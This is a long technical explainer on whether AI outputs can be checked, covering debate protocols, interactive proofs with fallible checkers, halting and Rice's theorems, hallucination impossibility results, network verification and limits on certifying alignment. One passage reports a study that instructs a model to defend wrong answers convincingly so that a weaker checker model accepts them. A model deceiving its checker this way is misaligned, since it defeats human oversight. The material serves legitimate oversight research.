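In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them at random.

Suppose a prover claims that object A ends in place 3 after a million swaps. The opponent asks where A was after the first 500,000. If the claimed final place is wrong, then whatever the prover answers, one half of the list of swaps has a correct starting place and a wrong final place. The opponent picks that half, asks where A was at its midpoint, and repeats the process. After 20 rounds only one swap is in dispute, and the judge can check it directly. If the prover's original claim is true and it answers honestly, its claims about every half are correct and the opponent can't win.

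The same method works for any computation that uses m bits of memory. The memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so a computation that stops takes at most 2ᵐ steps. About m rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to one step. With optimal play on both sides, a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE, without random numbers or polynomials.

But the honest debater may have to know the machine's state after an exponential number of steps. For a machine with 100 bits of memory, that can be about 10³⁰ steps. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed "doubly-efficient" debates in which the honest side always succeeds with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The debates are about a computation that occasionally relies on a person's judgement. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation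 as Interactive Proof* (2026) that these judgements count as correct by definition, and that the judge needs only a few of them to catch a wrong claim.

A dishonest debater can also make an error hard to locate. Suppose it claims that a 2,048-bit number has no factor in a certain range, and splits the range into a thousand parts. The opponent may have good reason to think the claim is false but be unable to say which part contains the factor. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of an argument is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win with about as much computation as the dishonest side. The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that small errors in the estimates don't greatly change the overall probability.

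*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical version of this idea to compare eight language models on mathematics. An answer counts as correct if no critic points out an error that judges uphold, such as a counterexample or a wrong step. Other models act as judges, and people decide when those models disagree. If the judges are right to uphold an error, the answer is wrong, but an answer without an upheld error may also be wrong, because its critics may have missed something that an ideal debater would have found.

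### Complexity classes for training proposals

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used complexity classes to compare proposals for training AI systems that people can't evaluate directly. He assumed that the human supervisor is a polynomial-time algorithm and that the trained model gets the best possible score, and asked how hard a problem the model could solve under each proposal.

Debate reaches PSPACE by this measure. If the debaters can also cross-examine each other, it reaches NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time. In "market making", one model predicts a person's opinion and another looks for arguments that would change it. Hubinger proved that this method reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. In amplification, a model learns from a person who consults copies of it. Hubinger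 first placed this method in PSPACE and soon raised it to EXP.

The main criticism is that real models don't reach the best possible score, and for EXP they certainly can't. A transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve only problems in P, and the time hierarchy theorem shows that EXP is larger than P, so no such transformer could give all the answers that Hubinger's optimal model gives, however it was trained. His classes therefore compare what the training methods would reward, and we can't infer from them what a trained model can do. When models fall short of the optimum, a false argument can win because the opponent fails to find the flaw.

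### Checkers that make mistakes

The theorems about interactive proofs also assume that the checker makes no mistakes. As in a long chain of thought, small error rates add up. If a language model handles each round of a 40-round sum-check correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes without a mistake only 67% of the time. A dishonest prover can arrange to pass every test except the last. If the model wrongly judges that last test as passed 1% of the time, it accepts about 1% of false claims, no matter how large the prime is.

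When asked for random numbers, the model may also pick some more often than others, and a prover could exploit this by preparing for those numbers. A short ordinary program with a good source of random numbers solves both problems, so there is little reason to use a neural network for this when the claim has a formal statement.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyse a checker who is a person questioning a language model, and allow both to make mistakes. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a properly executed check, and c the smallest chance that the person executes it properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

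1 − c(1 − q)

For example, let q be 1/2, as in Freivalds' test. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, a perfect checker needs five passed checks. If c is 0.9, each check lets a false claim through with probability at most 0.55, and the checker needs six. The 5% limit holds against any prover, even one that adapts its answers. But the guarantee for true claims gets much weaker, because even if the language model answers every question adequately, the person is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of getting all six checks right.

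In one of their examples, a person checks a claimed matrix product either by multiplying the two matrices directly or by running Freivalds' check five times, with the same total effort. The targets are at most a 5% chance of accepting a false product and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a true one. Direct multiplication misses the first target, at 6.2%, while the five checks meet both, at 3.3% and 8.9%. These results depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets, at 3.4% for each kind of error.

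Random checks work badly when an error affects only one item. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two talks at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check selects it one time in 100. With c at 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if her mistakes were independent, would miss the failed requirement about 1% of the time. Sum-check avoids this problem because its polynomials spread an error over almost all the points that the checker might pick.

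### Language models as prover and checker

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested an ordinary question-and-answer session between two language models, for which no value of q is known. The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five separate claims. The checker could accept the answer, reject it or question the weakest claim, and the prover could revise its answer.

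The classical guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over here because the checker relies on judgement to choose its questions and assess the replies, so nobody can calculate how likely it is to catch a false claim. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster give a different reason, that the guarantees rest on complexity assumptions that fail for language models. That isn't quite right, since interactive proofs are sound even against a prover with unlimited power.

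The May study and the September paper by Zhang and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are harder. The September paper reports how often the checker accepted the prover's first answer without any change to it:

| Prover and checker | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
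| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

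On GPQA Diamond, the first two checkers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, but they rejected a third or more of the right ones. The third prover made too few errors to show much about how well its checker caught them. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that the answers Haiku accepted were more likely to be right than those it rejected. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku questioned topics it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all.

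The figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond also depend on the version of the experiment. In the May study, the checker accepted 77% of answers unchanged, and 84% of those were right. When the instructions required at least one question before acceptance, it accepted 65% unchanged, and 90% of those were right. In the September paper, the figures were 55% and 94%.

In the May study, Sonnet also answered each question eight times with no checker. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Accepting only unanimous answers was at least as good a filter as questioning by Haiku in either May version, though it took eight model calls per question instead of about three or six.

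Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest prover. They gave Sonnet the correct answers and told it to defend wrong ones, without telling Haiku. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. These rates apply only to the two sets of instructions tested, whereas a soundness theorem would cover every strategy, including those of a prover trained against Haiku.

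## Claims that no checker of any kind can always settle

Most of the limits so far depend on a checker's depth, size or running time, and may disappear if the checker is given more of these, a certificate, or a prover it can question. But for some families of questions, no algorithm, including any neural network, is right every time, no matter how much time and memory it has.

### The halting problem

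The dispatcher might ask whether a route-planning program will ever stop on a given map. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this kind of question correctly for every program and input. The proof, like that of the time hierarchy theorem, reaches a contradiction by giving a program its own text. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. Someone could then write a program D that uses H to predict whether a program p stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that p stops, and stops if H predicts that p runs forever. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

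*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no program can answer a question correctly in every case, any program that always makes a prediction is wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers to those cases would make it a perfect predictor, which is impossible for such a question.

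The number of steps a program takes before stopping can serve as a certificate that it stops, because a checker can run the program for that many steps. No system of checkable certificates covers every program that runs forever. If one did, a computer could alternate between running a program and searching through all possible certificates that it runs forever. One of the two would eventually show whether the program stops, but no algorithm can determine this for every program.

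Mohsin and colleagues add that users ask such questions in practice, for example whether a loop in their code will terminate. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a particular loop may be easy to judge, such as one that counts down from ten. Other loops are very hard to judge even though they are short. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n above 2, and stop if they find any. Proving that this program never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

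### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can decide for every program whether it plans a valid route on every map. Such a checker could be used to decide whether any program p stops on an input x, which no algorithm can always do. The proof uses a new program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then runs a route planner known to be correct. This program plans valid routes if p stops and never produces a route if p runs forever, so the checker's answer would show whether p stops. The same method works for the claim that a program never outputs an illegal route, with a line that prints an illegal route in place of the planner.

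Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a command to delete files. It also doesn't cover what a program does in its first million steps on a given input, because a checker can determine that by running those steps.

### A truth function that contradicts every listed model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a related argument to show that every language model must answer some questions wrongly. It treats a model as a program that always stops and gives one answer to each question. A truth function f defines the single right answer to each question, and a model hallucinates if it disagrees with f at least once.

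The proof numbers the models and the questions, then chooses f so that its answer to question k differs from model k's answer. Here is an example with four models:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Truth function f | no | yes | no | yes |

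The list can be infinite if some program can generate it. Then f is computable, since a program can find model k, run it on question k and reverse the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that all current language models run in polynomial time. A program can list all polynomial-time programs by giving each one a step limit, so a single f differs from every such model on at least one question.

Further training does not remove this limit, because the list includes each model as it is after zero training examples, after one, after two and so on. The training examples come from f, so the proof avoids circularity by placing a version trained on the first j answers late enough in the list that those answers are already fixed.

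Xu and colleagues also construct a function that makes every listed model wrong infinitely often. Its answer to question k differs from the answers of all the models up to number k, so model 7 is wrong on question 7 and every later one. This construction needs more than two possible answers. For yes-or-no questions, the function can differ from one model at a time, in an order that returns to each model infinitely often, such as 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mohsin and colleagues try to define such an order, but their formula, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so it selects each model only once.

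The theorem still applies when a second model checks the first. Suppose the checker sends rejected answers back to the first model, up to a polynomial number of times. The two models and the rule that connects them form a single polynomial-time program from questions to answers. This program is already on the list, so f differs from it on some question. Xu and colleagues make the same point about groups of models, and Mohsin and colleagues make it about models that correct others.

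In the proof, however, f is chosen after the list. Because f is computable, some program outside the list answers every question correctly and could check all the listed models without error. That program must take more than polynomial time, or it would be on the list. It fails on another truth function, but no computable truth function makes every program fail. Every program fails on the halting problem, because its truth function isn't computable.

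### What the diagonal argument leaves open

The function f need not describe anything that people ask about. For example, if question 7 is whether Paris is in France and model 7 answers "yes", f makes "no" the right answer. Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. Some real questions work this way. If someone asks a model "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. But a second model given the first one's answer can easily identify it as wrong.

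Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises in first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof. This problem is undecidable, although every conclusion that does follow has a proof that a checker can verify. Polynomial-time models are unable to solve others, such as satisfiability, only if P differs from NP, and even then they may fail only on rare inputs.

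A model that is wrong on infinitely many questions can still have a tiny error rate. Suppose question k comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ. A model that is wrong only on the questions from number 21 onwards then has an error rate of about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough training data can bring the probability of error as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth function. They assume that the training answers are correct and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model is later asked.

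Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises its training examples. Very long questions are rare under any distribution, so its examples only need to cover nearly all the shorter questions likely to come up. This isn't practical, because a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ texts of ten tokens, and they show that huge amounts of data are unavoidable without some assumption about the truth function. But the result does show that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

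A checker can avoid wrong answers by abstaining, as it can under a limit on operations. To judge whether a program stops, for example, it can run the program for a million steps and answer "stops" if the program has stopped, "runs forever" if the program has returned to exactly the same state as before, and "unknown" otherwise. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that if it answers any question outside its training examples, some truth function makes that answer wrong. This matters only if the checker has no information about the truth function except those examples. If a checker multiplies 12 by 12 and gets 144, a function with a different value there doesn't make the answer wrong, because that function isn't multiplication. Xu and colleagues say that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that get information about the truth in another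 way, such as from a database.

### Learning to detect errors from examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines the kind of information a detector receives. In the paper's setting, the set K of all correct statements is one of a known list of candidate sets. The detector sees the members of K one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, and every member eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model under test would produce a given statement. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces a statement outside K. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

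Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when some algorithm can work out from the same examples which candidate set is K. Research on language learning since the 1960s has shown that this is impossible for many lists of candidates.

For example, suppose the candidates are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The model under test produces every positive whole number, so it hallucinates unless K is the full set. An adversary shows the detector only the number 1 until it guesses "hallucinates", which it must eventually do because K may be {1}. The adversary then does the same with 2, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and the model doesn't hallucinate, but the detector guesses "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

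Detection becomes possible for every list of candidate sets if the detector also receives incorrect statements labelled as incorrect. It guesses "hallucinates" once it finds that the model produces one of them, and never does so otherwise. If K is {1, 2}, the number 3 eventually appears with the label "incorrect", which proves that the model hallucinates.

The theorem applies to detectors of any architecture and computing power. After any finite number of correct examples, the two possibilities in the example (a finite set or all the numbers) may still look the same. More computation can't help a detector tell them apart, but a label lets even a very simple program do so. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback.

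The guarantee is also weak because it provides no way to tell whether the detector's current guess is final and doesn't specify how many labels the detector needs. The guarantee concerns whether a model ever errs, which is a much larger question than whether one answer is wrong. The impossibility result doesn't apply to a checker that can test a claim directly, for instance by adding up the legs of a route.

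### Proving properties of a given network

A checker may also have to judge another neural network. A feedforward network runs once from input to output and always stops, so a checker can in principle settle many claims about all its inputs. A typical claim is that no input in a given region leads to an output in a forbidden region, for example that no slight change to a photograph of a stop sign makes a classifier report a speed limit.

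Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether a forbidden output is possible is NP-complete, repairing flaws in a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. The networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The proof turns a formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

| Part of the formula | Calculation in the network |
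|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x |
| x or y or z | 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z) |
| All the brackets are true | The results for the brackets add up to their number |
| x is exactly 0 or 1 | max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ equals 0 |

The forbidden outputs are those that meet the last two conditions, and the network can produce one exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Proving that a network is safe in this sense is therefore coNP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer.

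If a forbidden output is possible, the prover can certify this by listing which ReLU units receive a positive input. With that list, the network's calculation becomes linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ such lists, so the problem is manageable when k is small. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with k, unless P equals NP.

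### Certifying alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses such results to argue more broadly that no procedure for checking alignment can be sound, complete and fast at once, where fast means polynomial time in the size of the system. An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend, and Agarwal assumes a mathematical definition of this that scores each system's behaviour over all inputs.

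Agarwal calls the first obstacle the semantic barrier. For feedforward networks, it is the NP-hardness just described. For systems that can carry out any algorithm, it is Rice's theorem, which applies because alignment is a property of behaviour that some systems have and others lack. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not in this second group, because they have fixed context windows and limited precision. The claim that every non-trivial property of a feedforward network is hard to check is too strong, since a checker can learn whether a network outputs 1 on a particular input by running it once.

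The second obstacle, the statistical barrier, is based on the assumption that no finite set of tests can determine whether a system is aligned. So for any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them, but only one is aligned. A checker given only those outputs must reach the same verdict on both systems, so it either accepts the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

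Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 if its input x, between 0 and 1, is greater than a stored number θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. But a checker that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even without reading θ, a checker can test the input 0.05, where the output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. This test leaves only the case θ = 0.05 undecided.

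The statistical barrier applies to checkers that see only outputs and have no decisive test. This is a serious restriction for language models. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that such a checker may have to try every text up to the maximum length. Agarwal argues that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. By contrast, if P equalled NP, a checker that can read the weights could decide in polynomial time whether a feedforward network can produce a forbidden output.

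The title of Agarwal's paper is also stronger than its theorems. Agarwal cites sorting algorithms as programs that people accept because of a proof. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, yet mathematicians have proved that many particular programs do. Similarly, Agarwal's theorems rule out a fast procedure that judges every AI system correctly, but they don't rule out a proof for a particular system. The lack of an agreed mathematical definition of alignment may be a greater obstacle.

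Agarwal describes three weaker guarantees that remain possible:

| The checker gives up | Method | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Exact solvers | A correct verdict on bounded networks and simple properties, after exponential time in the worst case |
| Completeness | Approximate bounds on the outputs | Every accepted claim is true for a chosen region of inputs |
| Soundness | Tests on sampled inputs | A limited probability of accepting a bad system |

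Agarwal tested the second with a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units. The claim was that the network's output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. These ranges are often too wide because the method ignores connections between numbers. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, it gives x − x, which is always 0, a range from −1 to 1. In Agarwal's test, the method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but could not certify the whole region.

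A network this small is easy to check exactly, so the experiment measures how loose the approximate bounds are, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theorems. Each ReLU unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value on that piece is at a corner.

The third guarantee takes few tests to establish if someone can recognise a bad output. If a system fails on at least 1% of inputs, the probability that it passes 300 independent random tests is below 5%. The tests must come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use, and they may miss rare or deliberately hidden failures. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient checker can detect certain kinds of harmful content or hidden behaviour.

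### Programs that a checker can settle

A limit on running time is enough to make many undecidable questions decidable. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer, applied repeatedly to their own output. The question is whether some input in a given region ever leads to a forbidden output:

| Limit on the number of repetitions | Difficulty |
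|---|---|
| A number T, written as T marks | NP-complete |
| A number T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The notation for the limit changes the length of the input. A limit of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short question in binary can allow a very long computation. It has been proved, without relying on any conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every NEXP-complete problem.

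The undecidable case also requires unlimited precision, because the network stores a Turing machine's tape in the digits of its numbers. If the four numbers that pass from one repetition to the next had 16 bits each, they would have at most 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. The network would have to repeat a combination within about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps, so the question would be decidable, though still impractical to answer.

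No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever reports a fault, even if we allow only programs that always stop. For any program p, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and reports a fault if p has stopped by then. The second program always stops, and it reports a fault for some n exactly when p stops. An algorithm that could decide whether such programs ever report a fault could therefore decide whether any p stops, which no algorithm can do.

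Stronger restrictions make such claims decidable for inputs of any length. Suppose an agent supplies a five-state machine that should track object A through any list of swaps. The checker compares it with a correct five-state machine by running both side by side. There are at most 25 pairs of states and ten possible swaps, so the checker needs at most 250 steps to explore every pair that can occur. If both machines give the same position for A in all those pairs, they give the same position for every list of swaps, however long.

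Agarwal and colleagues hope to check language models in a similar way. They approximate a transformer with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number attached to each transition. Researchers already have methods for analyzing these automata. So far the reduction covers only transformers with one layer.

Programmers can also use an ordinary programming language and write each program so that it is easy to prove. Take a program that divides a by b, where a and b are positive whole numbers. It starts with q = 0 and r = a. As long as r is at least b, it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. The programmer supplies the equation a = q × b + r as a guide for the proof. The checker confirms three things:

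- The equation is true at the start, because a = 0 × b + a.
- Each round keeps it true, because (q + 1) × b + (r − b) = q × b + r.
- Each round makes r smaller without taking it below zero, so the program stops, and r is then less than b.

These checks prove that q and r are the right quotient and remainder for all pairs of numbers. They don't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether a program is correct when it comes without a proof. It will reject some correct programs, including some that have no proof in its system. The dispatcher can accept these rejections if the agent that wrote her route planner can write another version with a proof.

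## How well trained models check, and why they fail

The dispatcher's checker is probably a language model that learned to check from examples, and no theorem guarantees that its verdicts are correct. Even if some setting of the weights would let the model judge every route correctly, training may not produce that setting. The way to find out how reliable the model is is to measure it. Models released in 2026 still make many checking errors, and so far there is little evidence that complexity classes explain them.

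### Parity and the limits of training

Trained transformers do badly at parity, even though transformers with ordinary softmax attention can compute it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a single layer is enough. A simplified transformer in which each position draws on only one other position can't compute parity.

One way to compute parity is to average the bits, which gives the fraction that are 1s, and then use the feed-forward step to convert that fraction into an answer. As the number of 1s in a 256-bit string goes from 0 to 256, the correct answer changes 256 times for parity but only once for majority.

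Suppose a slightly wrong weight makes the network's estimate of the number of ones 0.5% too high. A string with 128 ones then gives 128.64, which rounds to 129, so the parity verdict is wrong. The same happens for every count from 101 upwards. Random strings of this length almost always have more than 100 ones, so nearly every parity verdict is wrong. The same error makes the majority verdict wrong only on strings with exactly 128 ones, about 5% of random strings.

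Training changes the weights in small steps that should each reduce the error a little. This works poorly when a tiny change in one weight can reverse almost every verdict. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) reports that the error surface around trained networks becomes steeper for parity as inputs get longer, but hardly changes for majority. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly attributes the difficulty to error that oscillates strongly near some of the key weights. This would explain why Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers failed to fit even their training examples.

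The function FIRST returns the first bit of a string, so flipping that bit always changes the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, when inputs are long enough, almost all transformers have some strings where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. These transformers must therefore get FIRST wrong on some long inputs. Yet transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths, so a test at those lengths might never reveal the failure.

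### Examples needed to train a checker

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples are enough to learn a checker of step-by-step reasoning. They start with N candidate checkers, one of which is right about every step. For a neural network, the candidates would be the possible settings of its weights. The learner sees worked solutions, each with a label that says it is correct or identifies its first wrong step, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen checker errs on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source if the number of examples is at least

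(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of solutions agrees with all m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most N such candidates, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. For 2²⁰ candidates (about a million) and ε and δ both equal to 1%, about 1,850 examples are enough to keep this probability below δ.

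The formula is less useful for a large model. With a trillion 16-bit parameters, it gives about 10¹⁵ examples, which is sufficient, but training may need far fewer.

The guarantee also fails when a model uses the checker's feedback to revise its solutions. If the checker rejects the third step, the model can rewrite that step and resubmit until a version passes. If each wrong version has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass. The rewritten solutions also come from a different source than the checker's training examples, so its error rate on them could be much higher than 1%.

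Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a stricter goal. For most problems, the checker must reject every wrong solution, however it was produced. The number of examples needed depends on what they contain. If each training problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, it can treat anything that departs from them as wrong, and the formula above still applies. But if the learner sees one random correct solution per problem and no wrong ones, the number can grow in proportion to N itself.

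An example shows why. All possible solutions to a problem are divided into N equal blocks, and each of N candidate checkers rejects a different block and accepts the rest. One block is wrong, but the learner doesn't know which. Each correct example rules out only the block it came from, so after N/4 examples, at least 3N/4 blocks could still be the wrong one. A checker that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept something from at least N/4 of these blocks, so it accepts a wrong solution with probability at least 1/3. With 2²⁰ candidates, that risk remains even after 262,144 examples.

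This is a worst case, and the learner needs fewer examples when the candidates have more structure. Suppose there are 20 rules of inference, some of them valid, and each candidate allows a different subset. There are again 2²⁰ candidates, but the learner can accept a solution if every rule in it has appeared in a correct example. The number of examples it needs then grows with the number of rules instead of the number of candidates.

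Another remedy is to tolerate a few false acceptances. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study a checker that judges solutions one after another, in any order, while an expert reveals the first wrong step after each verdict. They count mistakes instead of examples. For 2²⁰ candidates, their bounds work out as follows:

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
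|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

In the example with blocks, a checker that can't risk any false acceptance may have to reject correct solutions from nearly every block. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it accepts everything until the expert corrects it. The correction identifies the wrong block, so the checker makes no further mistakes. These bounds hold for every sequence of solutions, including those from a model that keeps rewriting its work. But they require an expert who is always right and a setting in which one accepted error does no great harm.

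### Training on small problems and checking large ones

A checker trained on short answers may have to judge much longer ones. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) define when a transformer has learned a method that carries over to larger inputs. A transformer captures a task if, after training on inputs up to some size, it can reach any chosen accuracy below 100% on random larger inputs with a number of extra examples that grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the input size increases. If going from 100 items to 1,000 takes 500 extra examples, going from 100 to 10,000 may take 1,000.

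Davidovich and Ringel study transformers of infinite width, which can in principle compute any function. They prove that if such a network captures a task, some ordinary algorithm solves almost all inputs of size T in a number of steps that grows barely faster than T³. In the training this result covers, the network's output is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. A program can estimate each similarity in about T³ steps, and the number of examples grows very slowly with T. A fairly fast algorithm can therefore do what the trained network does, so the network can't capture a task that no such algorithm solves. The bound falls to about T² under an unproved assumption about how closely finite networks match infinite ones.

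In experiments with finite networks, transformers learned sorting and a copying task in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of a token and repeats what followed it. They also learned to search for a three-token string, though only on average over several training runs. They failed to learn parsing with a context-free grammar, as the T² bound predicts.

They also failed on shortest paths and on minimum cuts, which means separating two points in a network by removing as little capacity as possible. Both problems have algorithms fast enough for the bounds to allow capture, so the bounds don't explain these failures. Limited depth might explain them, since finding a shortest path is at least as hard as deciding whether a path exists, which no fixed number of layers can do for every map if TC0 differs from L. But Davidovich and Ringel also tried networks with 40 layers, which failed too.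 Their results cover only single predictions, so a model that writes out its steps might do better.

### Models that criticise their own answers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), an influential early study, tested GPT-4's self-checking on three kinds of problem: combining four numbers to make 24, planning how to rearrange objects such as blocks, and colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. After each attempt, GPT-4 criticised its own answer and tried again. In another version, an ordinary program that made no mistakes checked the answers instead.

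GPT-4 correctly coloured about 16% of the networks in one attempt, but only about 2% when it criticised its own answers, because it often rejected correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. When the program checked its answers instead, it coloured nearly 40% correctly. Detailed feedback from the program added little, as GPT-4 did almost as well when it just tried again after each rejection.

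The complexity of the task can't account for these false rejections. Checking a colouring means comparing the two colours at the ends of each link, and an AC0 circuit can do this for all links at once. GPT-4 could also write out each comparison.

A reliable checker is useful even if it can only accept or reject. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues analyse a model that gets each next step right with some minimum probability. If that probability is one half, the model completes a 20-step solution without error about once in a million attempts. With a perfect checker and up to ten tries at each step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. They prove that a learned checker can give a similar improvement, and that its false acceptances limit how often the final solution is right. This assumes that every step the checker accepts leaves a way to finish the problem.

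### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), the study that Sikka and Sikka cite. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models solved small towers but almost never solved towers of about ten disks. As the towers neared the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much.

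Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as an author. He later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained errors, but two of its objections received wide attention. One was that the models had to print every move and could run out of space. At ten tokens per move, a 15-disk puzzle takes about 330,000 tokens, well above a limit of 64,000. But a ten-disk puzzle takes only about 10,000, so output length alone doesn't explain the failures at that size.

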